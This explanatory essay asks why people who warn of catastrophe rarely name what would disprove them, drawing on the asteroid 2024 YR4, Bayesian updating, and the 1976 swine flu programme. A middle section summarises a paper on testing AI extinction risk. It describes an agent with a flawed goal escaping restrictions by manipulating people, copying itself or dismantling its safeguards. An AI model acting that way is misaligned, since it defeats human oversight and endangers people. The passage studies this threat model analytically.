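# Why people who warn of catastrophe avoid saying what would prove them wrong

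## What is a disconfirmation criterion, and does a sound warning need one?

Some people and organisations publicly warn that a catastrophe is likely enough to act on. Health officials have done this about influenza, atmospheric scientists about burning oil wells and a warming climate, and AI researchers about machines that people might fail to control. A disconfirmation criterion is an observation, named in advance, that would make the warner withdraw the warning or lower its stated probability by a stated amount. For example, a warner might say, "If no second outbreak appears by March, I will halve my estimate." A promise to "follow the evidence" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't specify what the warner would look for or how much they would change their estimate.

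Many people who warn of catastrophe never give a disconfirmation criterion. Some worry about their reputation, since the public remembers a false alarm even if the warning was reasonable at the time. Others worry that people will stand down once the criterion is met, even though the hazard remains or is still growing. Someone with an interest in the outcome can also game a criterion by meeting or invoking its wording without the change in danger it was meant to track. And many hazards lack a person or body with the authority to declare a criterion met. But warners who give no criterion lose credibility, because a listener has little reason to trust a warning that nothing could count against.

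How much weight the worries deserve depends partly on whether a warning can be sound if nothing would count against it. An asteroid is a good first case because almost nothing about it was in dispute.

### An asteroid with published thresholds

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after its closest pass by Earth. Three centres that compute orbits, at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy, soon calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured its diameter at 60 metres, give or take 7, according to *2024 YR4*, a summary page from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN). The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, injuring more than 1,500 people, was about 20 metres across.

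The warning network (IAWN), a collaboration of observers and modellers that works on a United Nations recommendation, already had a rule for such a case. According to its *Final Notification* (2025), it warns of any object bigger than about 10 metres whose probability of impact exceeds 1%, and sends a further notice if the probability drops back below 1%. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych's (2025) review for NASA's planetary defence office, reports that all three centres agreed on 27 January 2025 that the probability had passed 1%. Two days later the network notified the UN's space office, the first time it had done so outside an exercise.

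The probability kept climbing for three weeks. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that it rose from 2.3% to reach 3.1% on 18 February, the highest figure NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% after observations from the following night, and to 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, within days. The network sent its closing notice on 24 February. The three centres calculated slightly different peaks (3.1% for NASA, 2.8% for ESA and 2.3% for NEODyS), but this didn't affect the verdict, because all three peaks were above the threshold and all three centres put the probability far below it within a week.

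ESA (2025) explained at the time that the estimated chance of impact rose and then collapsed because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because astronomers had blundered and retracted their estimate. Suppose the asteroid could be in any of 1,000 equally likely places on the day in question, and Earth covers 10 of them, all close together. The chance of a hit is 1%. A night's observations then rule out half of the places. The chance doubles to 2% if Earth's 10 are among the 500 that remain, and falls to zero if they are not. These two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and their average is the original 1%.

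The astronomers also predicted this pattern. In January Davide Farnocchia, who computes orbits for NASA, told colleagues that the probability would likely reach 1%, and his colleague Paul Chodas said it might rise to 4 or 5% before, he hoped, dropping to zero. The Torino Scale, a public scale of impact hazards from 0 to 10, is worded with the same expectation. NASA's description of level 3, which 2024 YR4 reached, states that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0. That wording comes from a revision by an international working group, which wanted withdrawn warnings to look routine. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object group, told Astronomy in *Impact risk scale revised* that the public had seen NASA predict impacts and withdraw them a day later, which hurt the programme's credibility.

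A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead. Borzych records that this chance had grown to 3.8% by April 2025, when the asteroid became too faint for ground telescopes, and that a position measured by the Webb telescope in May raised it to 4.3%. In March 2026, NASA (2026) used two more Webb observations to rule out a lunar impact as well. The agency added that the estimate had changed because astronomers knew the asteroid's path better, not because the path had shifted.

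That last point largely explains why the case is so clear. The danger stayed the same while people measured it, so a low reading in February 2025 could not be out of date by March. Nobody disputed the mechanics used to turn a telescope image into a probability, and three recognised centres did the calculations. The asteroid could not change course in response to the threshold. The network's January 2025 notice can therefore be remembered as a false alarm that was reasonable when it was given. Few of the catastrophes that people warn about have even two of these advantages.

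### Why evidence for a warning implies evidence against it

The averaging in the asteroid example holds for every warning, tidy or not. Write H for the claim that the warning is right, and E for a precursor, an event that one would expect before the catastrophe if the warning is right. P(H) is the probability a person gives to H before looking for the precursor. P(H|E) is the probability they should give it after seeing the precursor, and P(H|not E) the probability after looking and finding nothing. Since the precursor either appears or does not,

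P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E).

Belief before looking is therefore a weighted average of the two beliefs one might hold after looking, so it cannot be lower than both. If seeing the precursor would raise belief in the warning, failing to see it must lower that belief. The only exception is a precursor that was certain to appear or certain not to, because looking for it teaches nobody anything. A warner who would have cited an event as support is committed to treating its absence as evidence against the warning, whether or not they have told anyone.

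How far the precursor's absence should lower a warner's belief depends on the probabilities they assign. Suppose they give the catastrophe a probability of 0.20, and think the precursor has a probability of 0.6 if the warning is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The overall probability of seeing the precursor is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. By Bayes' rule, seeing it raises their belief to 0.12 / 0.36, or about 0.33, and not seeing it lowers their belief to 0.08 / 0.64, or 0.125. The average of these two results, weighted by the probability of each, must equal the original 0.20.

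The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the warning is right, divided by its probability if the warning is wrong. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio near 1 barely changes belief. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.3, or 2, if this precursor appears, and 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, if it doesn't. A prior probability of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.57 gives odds of about 0.14, which is again a probability of 0.125.

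Some hazards give little advance sign. Suppose a precursor has a probability of 0.35 if the warning is right and 0.30 if it is wrong, because the precursor has other common causes and the catastrophe usually happens without it. The precursor's absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.70, or about 0.93, and lowers the probability that the warning is right only from 0.20 to 0.19. A warner who barely changes their estimate when the precursor fails to appear is therefore reasoning correctly.

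| | Hazard with a clear precursor | Hazard with little advance sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the precursor if the warning is right | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the precursor if the warning is wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Belief after the precursor appears (from 0.20) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Belief after one absence | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| Belief after ten independent absences | about 0.001 | about 0.11 |

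The bottom row shows why a warner cannot keep dismissing absences indefinitely. Ten absences of the weak kind multiply the odds by 0.93 ten times, which roughly halves them and lowers belief to about 0.11. This calculation assumes that the ten are independent, meaning that once we know whether the warning is right, learning about one absence gives no information about the others. Real precursors often share a cause. If a single fact, such as a shortage of equipment that all ten require, explains every absence, then the ten are little more evidence than one, and belief should stay near 0.19. Much of the disagreement between a warner and a critic who points to years of calm is about whether the absences are independent.

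The identity also explains an imbalance that makes warners look evasive. It implies that the fall in belief when a precursor doesn't appear equals the rise when it does, multiplied by P(E) / P(not E). That multiplier is tiny when the precursor is improbable. For example, if a precursor has only a 1% chance of appearing and would raise belief from 0.20 to 0.90, its absence lowers belief to 0.193. So a warner can honestly describe several discoveries that would almost prove the case and be unable to describe a single one that would disprove it.

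If some possible observation would support a warning, another must count against it, which is more than some warners admit. Critics tend to ask for more still, but the observation need not be decisive, and the mathematics doesn't require the warner to publish it beforehand. Publishing it does help listeners judge the warning. After a quiet year, a warner can say they never expected signs so soon, and unless they said in advance how likely those signs were, nobody else can tell whether this is true or whether they changed their expectations afterwards.

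### Impossible to test, or impossible to test in time

People use "unfalsifiable" for two different defects. A strictly unfalsifiable claim is compatible with every possible observation. "Disaster will come one day" is an example, because however long the calm lasts, disaster could still come later. A practically unfalsifiable claim is testable in principle, but not by any observation available before it would be too late to act. For example, a warning that an untried machine will destroy the building when first switched on can be tested by switching it on, but that test would destroy the building if the warning were correct.

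Only strict unfalsifiability is a fault in the claim itself. Practical unfalsifiability depends on instruments, time and money, so it can change. The asteroid 2024 YR4 nearly became an example. If its impact probability had still been above 1% when it faded from view in the spring of 2025, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for another good look from the ground, only four years before the possible impact. Governments would meanwhile have faced a decision about a deflection mission with no new data. Borzych reports the radar astronomer Lance Benner's judgement that images from the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would likely have taken the asteroid off the risk list early on. The claim "this object may hit Earth in 2032" would have been the same in both cases, but the means of checking it would have differed.

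Someone who warns of catastrophe may be unable to name a timely test because the danger is hard to see coming, so the lack of a test doesn't make the warning empty or false. Adding a date or an expected early sign is enough to expose a strictly unfalsifiable warning to some evidence, though the revised warning may still be untestable in practice.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Critics often call warnings about AI unfalsifiable, which has led to a disagreement over what the word means. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, holds that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. They are falsifiable relative to each other if people can expect to meet evidence that would shift their confidence from one to the other. On his view, calling a single theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which is then just as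 unfalsifiable. Martin Randall, another participant in the AI risk debate, defends the more familiar usage, in which a single theory is falsifiable if some observation could contradict it.

Randall argues from an asymmetry between the claim that Jesus will return and the claim that he will not. Jesus's return would refute the denial, but no finite run of days without it would refute either claim. Warnings of catastrophe have the same grammatical form as the prophecy, so on this account the warner has to make them refutable by attaching a date or a precursor. Randall adds that a theory that allows every outcome its rivals predict, such as one on which the sky might or might not be green, is less exposed to refutation than they are.

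Kokotajlo replies that an uneventful day does count slightly against the prophecy. Someone who expects the return must assign some probability to it happening tomorrow, while someone who denies it assigns almost none, so each quiet day is weak evidence for the denial. Enough quiet days would effectively refute the prophecy. He notes that some well-regarded cosmological theories also fail the strict standard, since they allow a tiny probability of any sequence of experiences.

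The arithmetic from earlier in the section supports Kokotajlo on what evidence is, because no one can calculate a likelihood ratio without a figure for what the rival view predicts. It also supports Randall on what a warner has to supply. Suppose a warner's theory gives the catastrophe a 5% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, or 50% overall, and a listener starts with a confidence of 0.20 in this theory against a rival on which nothing will happen. One quiet year lowers that confidence to 0.19, and ten lower it to 0.11. The listener can calculate these figures only because the warner spread the risk over definite years. A warner who declines to say when can always treat the quiet years as ones in which they expected nothing, so the ratio stays at 1 and the slow refutation Kokotajlo describes never begins.

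If falsifiability is a relation between rival theories, a warner accused of being unfalsifiable should ask which rival the critic has in mind. Kokotajlo's example is a fire in a room. People who said the fire would spread made a risky prediction against those who said it would go out, and they were right. But they have not yet made a prediction that distinguishes their view from that of an optimist who agrees that the fire will spread but expects the occupant to survive. The optimist hasn't either, and so needs to state a disconfirmation criterion just as much as the warner does. If falsifiability is instead a property of a single theory, past success against a different opponent does not help, and the warner still has to say what would count against the part of the theory that remains in dispute.

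Both sides have a point, but the relational view is easy to overuse. If two theories predict the same observations up until the catastrophe, those observations support both equally and don't make the warning more probable. Listeners are left with their prior beliefs and their own judgment of the arguments. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that relations of evidential support are too complicated for a single simple criterion to sort one from the other. That seems right for warnings too. It is better to ask what the warner expects to see, how strongly they expect it, and what the other side expects than to ask whether the warning is falsifiable.

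### When the test leaves out the danger

When an experiment would be unsafe, researchers can sometimes study a model instead. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether a model could be used to evaluate the warning that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They suspect that it may not be possible. They call this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation, originally from economics, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and ask what a model would have to contain before it could provide evidence either way.

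They begin with the example of a rocket that Alice has built and pointed at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob agree to settle the matter with a model. The model can be crude and get the masses and distances wrong, but if the Moon stands still in it, it is useless, however elegant it is. Even if the rocket hit the Moon in every run, Alice would learn nothing about whether Bob is right, because the model leaves out the motion his argument is about.

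The argument for extinction has four steps. First, people cannot fully specify what they value, because ideas like "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart, since almost anything can serve as a resource. Third, humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them. Fourth, restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent, which could work through people, build copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something its designers never thought of.

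Kovarik and colleagues derive from each step a feature that a model must have. Human concepts cannot be basic ingredients of the modelled world, so a toy problem with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" fails. Nearly everything in that world must be open to modification. Some outcome must stand for human extinction, which rules out most existing test environments. The agent needs at least one of the escape routes from the fourth step. The modeller must also have made an honest attempt at realism. For a rigorous theoretical result, an outstanding team of experts would have to be able to find near-optimal strategies for the agent and prove them near-optimal. Simple games and small decision problems meet only this last requirement, which is the only one the real world fails.

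Each added feature makes the model harder to solve, so the paper concludes that a rigorous theoretical test might be extremely difficult. An experimental test might require building ever more powerful AI, which is what the warning is about. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

The tests that a critic can readily propose as a disconfirmation criterion, such as a simulation or a small system in a restricted setting, may give a good result even if the danger is real. A good result then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a warner who declines to stake anything on it is behaving like Bob in front of the motionless Moon. But if the setting leaves the danger out, a bad result is as uninformative as a good one. If the warner would count a bad result as support, the identity requires a good result to lower their estimate of the danger.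 That drop can be much smaller than the rise from a bad result only if they thought a bad result was improbable beforehand.

The argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests, as Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge. They list features that a model needs and show that none is redundant, but they only conjecture, from the way complexity accumulates, that every model with those features is intractable. The demand for provably near-optimal strategies is also very strict. Engineers learn a good deal about bridges and aircraft without proving anything optimal, and Kovarik and colleagues grant that an environment which fails only this requirement could still be useful for experiments. They also allow that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. For instance, researchers might test whether restrictions hold against increasingly strong agents without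 representing extinction. Such a test would bear on a single step of the warner's argument, and the warner could say in advance how much their overall probability depends on that step.

### Hard to test, and held with confidence

If a warning is hard to test, every observation anyone can make in time may be about equally likely whether the warning is right or wrong. In that case, a person who says "I cannot rule this out, and I would put it at 10 or 20%" is reporting uncertainty and has claimed little that tests would need to support. Whether to act on the warning depends mostly on how bad the catastrophe would be and how burdensome the precautions would be. But a person who says 95% has ruled out nearly all the ways things might turn out well. They cannot have done so by observation, because by their own account observation hardly bears on the question.

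Ten independent absences of the weak precursor lower the cautious warner's probability of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.11, and the confident warner's from 0.95 to 0.90. It would take about forty absences before the confident warner thought the catastrophe less likely than not. Both update by the same rule on the same evidence, but the confident warner started with a much higher probability, so it is fair to ask what that probability was based on. It is equally fair to ask this of a sceptic who puts the danger at a fraction of one per cent.

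In some fields, people can be confident about an untested event because similar events have been tested. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse for the year 2500 with near certainty, though nobody alive will check it, because they have used the same mechanics to predict a very large number of eclipses that people did check. A novice playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, because many novices have played many grandmasters. A catastrophe without precedent has no such record, so a high probability for it has to rest on a chain of argument. Someone who confidently warns of one can still say which step in the argument matters most, and how far the probability would fall if that step turned out to be wrong.

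## Why did the planners of the 1976 swine flu programme name no stopping point?

In 1976, officials set out to vaccinate the whole United States against swine flu without being confident that a catastrophe was coming. Most of their expert advisers privately thought the odds were well against one. The officials acted because a pandemic (a worldwide epidemic) was possible and there was time to prepare for it. But they never said what would lead them to stop, even after one of their advisers asked.

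Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a Harvard physician, to find out how the government had reached its decisions. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) draws on interviews with the participants about their motives, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of people warning of catastrophe without saying what would prove them wrong. The participants' memories call for some caution, because they were looking back on what many people by then called a fiasco. Neustadt and Fineberg tried to get three to five accounts of each meeting.

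### One outbreak at an army camp

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the flu in the camp was the Victoria strain then in circulation, but on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four cases, including the dead man's. Investigators later confirmed thirteen cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught swine flu.

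The virus had evidently passed from person to person, and few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the circulating strains, and leading experts believed that pandemics reliably followed such a change. It was also related to the virus they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. But searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no further spread. The northern flu season was nearly over by March, so officials could learn little about the following winter from a quiet spring and summer at home.

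### Alexander's question

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on immunisation met under its director, David Sencer. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, that nobody could predict how severe it would be, and that manufacturers should start making vaccine. For once, someone had found a new strain early enough to vaccinate most of the country before the next winter.

Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's school of public health, was the main advocate of a pause. He believed doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million bodies. Harold Schmeck, a New York Times reporter who was observing, recalled that Alexander asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and start stockpiling instead. Alexander wanted the answer in terms of both the progress of the preparations and the progress of the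 disease, but Schmeck said the question "was not answered".

Other members remembered only something vague about stockpiling. Alexander was a mild man, known for urging caution, and he made no speech. In *Sencer Decides*, their chapter on the meeting, Neustadt and Fineberg also hold Sencer responsible, because as chairman he chose not to encourage Alexander to say more.

Alexander soon gave his own answer in a letter to Sencer that spring, which Neustadt and Fineberg quote in the chapter *Field Trials*. He agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine but saw no need to give it without another swine flu outbreak. If no significant outbreak had appeared by September, he wrote, there was time to be cautious. An outbreak at home or in the southern hemisphere, where winter would come first, would end the case for waiting. This was a usable test of the warning, with a date, so the science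 of 1976 did not prevent anyone from naming one.

### What the participants said about their motives

CDC staff expected blame whatever happened. One of them said that if a pandemic came, people would be angry because they couldn't get shots when they wanted them, or because they caught something else and thought the vaccine had failed. If no pandemic came, the same person expected the CDC to be accused of wasting public money and crying wolf. The staff went ahead anyway because preventing disease was their profession and they had no time to disprove the danger.

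Sencer also heard a more one-sided version from a senior colleague, either John Seal or Harry Meyer (Seal could not remember which). The colleague argued that if people died in a pandemic and it then came out that officials had made the vaccine and put it in the refrigerator, the public would conclude that they had done nothing. A stopping point would have committed officials to refrigerating the vaccine under stated conditions, and if the pandemic had then arrived late, critics could have quoted that commitment against them. Sencer made a similar comparison in a memorandum to David Mathews, Califano's predecessor as health secretary, writing that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary death.

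Fear of crying wolf seems to have had much less influence at the top. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that they could find nobody from Sencer upwards who had considered how the programme might affect the CDC's credibility. Staff who raised the matter, or later believed they had, got nowhere.

The advisers also disliked giving numbers. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%, although Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, thought one very likely. They didn't argue over these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgement, not science. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to give a figure to Mathews or President Gerald Ford. Yet some of the experts later gave estimates anonymously for an academic study.

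Because no one had put a number on the risk, the warning grew stronger as it passed between officials. Sencer's memorandum described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Cooper's deputy told Mathews that the probability was "unknown", which Mathews took as reason enough to act. The same day, five days after the advisers met, Mathews wrote to the budget director that there would be a major epidemic and that projections put the deaths at one million.

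Naming a stopping point would also have forced the advisers to discuss their disagreements. Neustadt and Fineberg imagine one expert who expects a mild pandemic and another who thinks a pandemic unlikely but severe if it comes. Both can vote for vaccination without an argument, but they would give different answers if asked what would change their minds. A run of mild cases would reassure the second expert but not the first, who expected mild cases and favoured vaccination anyway. Only the decision-maker has much reason to want that conversation, and even a decision-maker may prefer a simple consensus.

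The remaining reason was administrative. Vaccine manufacturers grow the virus in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the season's production. Sencer and Millar (2006) recalled in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers would normally slaughter the roosters at this point and then be unable to resume production for several months. (Donald Millar ran the programme within the CDC.) This created a real deadline of about two weeks for ordering the vaccine, but not for injecting it, which could not start before the summer.

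Sencer's memorandum combined manufacture, planning and inoculation into a single "go or no go" decision. Ford's staff saw no reason to separate them. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled thinking, "So why decide twice?" The president already had plenty of decisions to make, and holding back part of the plan might make him look indecisive. Ford announced the whole programme on 24 March, and nobody scheduled a later decision where a stopping point could have applied.

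### Could the virus outrun the vaccine?

The CDC had a better argument against stockpiling than any of these, and Sencer's staff had reviewed it the day before the advisers met. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop after vaccination, but an infected person falls ill within days. Air travellers could carry the virus across the country while clinics were still calling in their workers. Officials called this "jet-spread".

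In May, CDC staff quantified the argument in a study that Neustadt and Fineberg reprint. They considered a stockpile ready for 160 million people and a campaign that would begin when the virus reappeared. Publicity, hiring and training would take two to four weeks, and giving the injections with 4,000 jet injectors would take about seven more, for a total of nine to eleven. They compared this timetable with the only two pandemics they thought could serve as models.

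| Weeks after the first isolation of the virus | 1957 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First outbreak among civilians | 3 | 7 |
| Outbreaks in at least a third of the states | 10 | 12 |
| Peak of the epidemic | 14 | 15 |
| Latest finish for vaccination to give immunity before a third of the states had outbreaks | 8 | 10 |

The campaign would finish about a week too late. The staff did not count the time needed to confirm that the virus was back, which would have made the campaign even later. They also admitted that this virus might spread more slowly than those in the two earlier pandemics. Money was not the obstacle, since stockpiling for a year would add only $7–8 million to a programme costing about $135 million.

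The one-week shortfall depends heavily on the staff's assumptions. Neustadt and Fineberg object to the assumptions that clinics would close on Sundays, that many workers would need recruiting and training after the alarm, and that commitment would fade during the wait. Opening on Sundays would fit the 40 days of injections into less than six weeks, which alone would roughly close the gap. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, proposed in June that local volunteer brigades be trained in advance. One state health commissioner claimed that his state could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks, because volunteers turn up in a real emergency.

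The programme's actual pace suggests otherwise. Vaccinating 160 million people in seven weeks would have required about 23 million injections a week. In the second week of November, when the campaign was well under way, clinics gave 6.4 million. A visible outbreak would have drawn more people and more helpers to the clinics, but nobody can show that it would have more than tripled the pace.

Speed was therefore a serious objection to waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone, but a weaker reply to Alexander's question about what would make officials stop. They could have named a quiet winter in the southern hemisphere, or good evidence that the disease was mild. Perhaps the planners thought that even a 2% chance justified vaccinating everybody, and that nothing they could observe before the autumn would lower the chance enough to matter. In that case the warning was unfalsifiable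 in practice, for a respectable reason, and they could have told Ford so, which would have let him know that he was buying insurance against an unlikely event.

### A probability that could not fall

In the early summer, insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so the manufacturers held their vaccine in bulk and would not bottle it. The programme needed help from Congress, and on 19 July Ford met Mathews and Cooper. Ford asked whether their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said no. A pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown.

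By then, most specialists sensed that the odds of a pandemic were falling each week. But Ford's advisers gave him no estimate of those odds that could be lowered as the quiet months passed, and as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown.'" Ford had not publicly stated any condition under which he would reconsider, and he decided to continue the programme.

An invented example shows how a stated probability could have helped. Suppose an adviser initially put the chance of a pandemic at 10%. Suppose the adviser also thought there was a 60% chance of seeing another outbreak somewhere by September if a pandemic was coming, and no chance otherwise. Finding no outbreak by then would lower the adviser's estimate to about 4%. Ford might still have gone ahead, but he could have weighed the falling risk against the programme's growing difficulties.

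Congress passed the necessary law in August, after a deadly, unexplained illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia raised fears of swine flu for a few days. It was a different disease, later called Legionnaires' disease. Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received a shot by 16 December. In that time, only one case of swine flu with no direct link to pigs appeared, in Missouri.

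In late November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. Early figures suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk of the syndrome by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. Califano removed Sencer a few weeks after taking office.

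The programme thus ended because a rare side effect appeared in the absence of any disease, a condition for stopping that nobody had stated beforehand. Sencer and Millar point out that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of vaccination would have outweighed such a small risk. Officials could have worked this out in the spring. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance for the programme, expected some neurological complications and considered Guillain-Barré one of three likely kinds. But nobody asked what even a few cases would mean for the programme if no pandemic came.

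### Two remedies

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the best way to prepare for a later review was to break the decision into parts and attach a probability to each. Experts who gave different numbers would have to explain why, which would reveal their assumptions. But they expected doctors to resist this, so *Reflections* offers Alexander's question as the nearest substitute: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" The words "to what" matter because officials had options between vaccinating everybody and doing nothing, such as protecting only the old and the chronically ill. Neustadt and Fineberg advise putting a version of the question to every expert group, whatever its specialty. They also warn that a decision-maker who wants detailed answers will have to insist on them.

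Their other remedy was an automatic trigger. The government would order the vaccine and prepare to give it, but would start mass vaccination only after a publicly understood event, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer might have feared that a hostile budget office or a White House in the middle of an election would refuse to act when the time came. An automatic rule would have addressed that fear by making the decision in advance. It would also have kept the vaccine in storage by default until the virus returned, whereas under the programme Ford announced, vaccination would go ahead unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

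Some officials were already using triggers without announcing them. In June, trials showed that a single dose of the milder vaccine did not immunise children, while the stronger one gave many of them reactions such as high fever. One participant told Neustadt and Fineberg that everyone there understood children would get single shots of the stronger vaccine only if there was another outbreak, and a big one. A few health departments, including New York City's, took the federal money and put off aggressive action until they saw signs of a pandemic.

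### Would the trigger have worked?

There was no second outbreak in 1976, so the trigger would have kept most of the vaccine in storage. Waiting for it would have lost almost no protection before October, because an insurance dispute kept the vaccine from the public until then. But the CDC's stockpiling study assumed that high-risk people would still receive a combined vaccine against Victoria and swine flu, and manufacturers planned about 30 million doses of it. Some cases of Guillain-Barré might therefore have occurred anyway.

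It would have been harder to decide what to do if the virus had come back. Neustadt and Fineberg don't say how large a second outbreak should be to trigger a national campaign, and Fort Dix shows why that size is difficult to set. As many as 500 people caught the virus there before it vanished. A trigger of that size could have launched the campaign against another outbreak that was about to die out. Waiting for a larger outbreak would have used up weeks that the campaign needed.

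False reports would have been a problem too. Sencer and Millar list mistaken laboratory findings from Washington, Boston, Virginia and Taiwan, so someone would have had to verify an outbreak before it counted. In Philadelphia, laboratories ruled out swine flu within days, but the CDC's timetable didn't allow for even that short a delay.

Whether a late start could have worked depends largely on the goal. CDC staff wanted the whole country immune before a third of the states had outbreaks, while Alexander had a more modest aim. He said that if flu reached Denver, officials could immunise Seattle, because everybody would move fast. His letter added that a late start could still weaken later waves, and in 1918 the second wave was deadlier than the first. The staff's own figures partly support him. A campaign lasting nine to eleven weeks, plus two weeks for immunity to develop, would have ended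 before the epidemic's peak in both 1957 and 1968. At the pace clinics achieved in November 1976, it would have ended well after both peaks.

The planners' later views are mixed. Richard Krause directed the federal institute for infectious diseases in 1976, and critics later accused him of responding too slowly to AIDS. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he still describes the argument against stockpiling as strong, but allows that officials may have acted too soon on swine flu. He cites a later calculation that each person infected with the Fort Dix virus would have passed it to only 1.1 or 1.2 others, which suggests that it would not have caused a major epidemic. A virus that spread so slowly would probably have left plenty of time to wait for a trigger, but nobody had made the calculation in 1976. Sencer and Millar maintain that it is better to overreact than to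 underreact when lives are at stake, but concede that the decision to begin immunising on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question.

Waiting for a trigger before vaccinating would probably have worked against a slow virus, but with one as fast as the 1957 strain, it would have let the disease reach many cities before most people were immune. Officials had to decide how much early illness they would risk to avoid vaccinating some 200 million people against a virus that might never return. None of the four options in Sencer's memorandum separated making the vaccine from giving it, so Ford never had that choice.

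## What does a warner stand to lose by naming a criterion?

Health officials in 1976 expected blame whether or not swine flu arrived, and naming a stopping point would have given their critics something to quote. Anyone who warns of a catastrophe faces a similar problem. A simple model with invented numbers helps show when fear for their reputation would be enough to keep a warner from naming a criterion.

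### When silence pays

Suppose a warner names a disconfirmation criterion. If nobody ever declares it met, the warner gains G in credibility for having taken a risk. If somebody does declare it met, the warner loses L. Call the probability of such a declaration q. A warner who withholds a criterion avoids this gamble but pays K, because some listeners discount a warning that nothing could count against. A warner who cared only about reputation would name a criterion when

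(1 − q)G − qL > −K,

which is the same as q < (G + K) / (G + L).

If G is 2, L is 10 and K is 1, a public retraction hurts the warner five times as much as an unmet criterion helps. The warner then names a criterion only if q is below 3/12, or 0.25.

q is the probability that somebody declares the criterion met, not the probability that the warning is wrong. People can declare it met even when the warning is right, because an instrument gives a false reading, a quiet year is luck, or an opponent stretches the wording. Suppose a warner is 90% sure of being right, and a declaration would follow 80% of the time if the warning were wrong and 20% of the time if it were right. Then q is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.26, and the warner doesn't name a criterion. Mistaken declarations account for more than two-thirds of that figure. If better wording cut their rate from 20% to 5%, q would fall to 0.125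 and the same warner would name a criterion.

The model's result is stranger for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth preparing for, as most of the swine flu advisers did. On the same assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 10% has a q of 0.74 and would name a criterion only if L were about 2 instead of 10. L ought to be small for such a person, who said the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen, but in practice that depends on whether listeners remember the 10%.

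A warner can also lower q by choosing a criterion that is nearly impossible to meet. Listeners who notice will give the warner less credit for naming it, so G falls too.

### Vague wording as protection

Many experts avoid this risk by never saying anything definite enough to be proved wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored experts' forecasts since the 1980s, explained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that people who see "could" or "might" in isolation take it to mean anything from about a 10% chance to about an 85% chance (Tetlock, 2015). So if a commentator writes that a policy could set off a violent backlash, without giving a date or conditions, the warning is vivid but nobody can score it. Tetlock calls this vagueness a survival skill. Events often surprise forecasters, and a commentator who wants to keep a following needs room to explain the surprises away.

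Vague wording keeps q near zero, and it preserves some of G because the forecast still sounds bold. Vagueness works best if K is also small. The blog post *Tetlock Wisdom* suggests that K is small, because audiences mainly want to associate themselves with impressive people and don't much care whether the forecasts come true.

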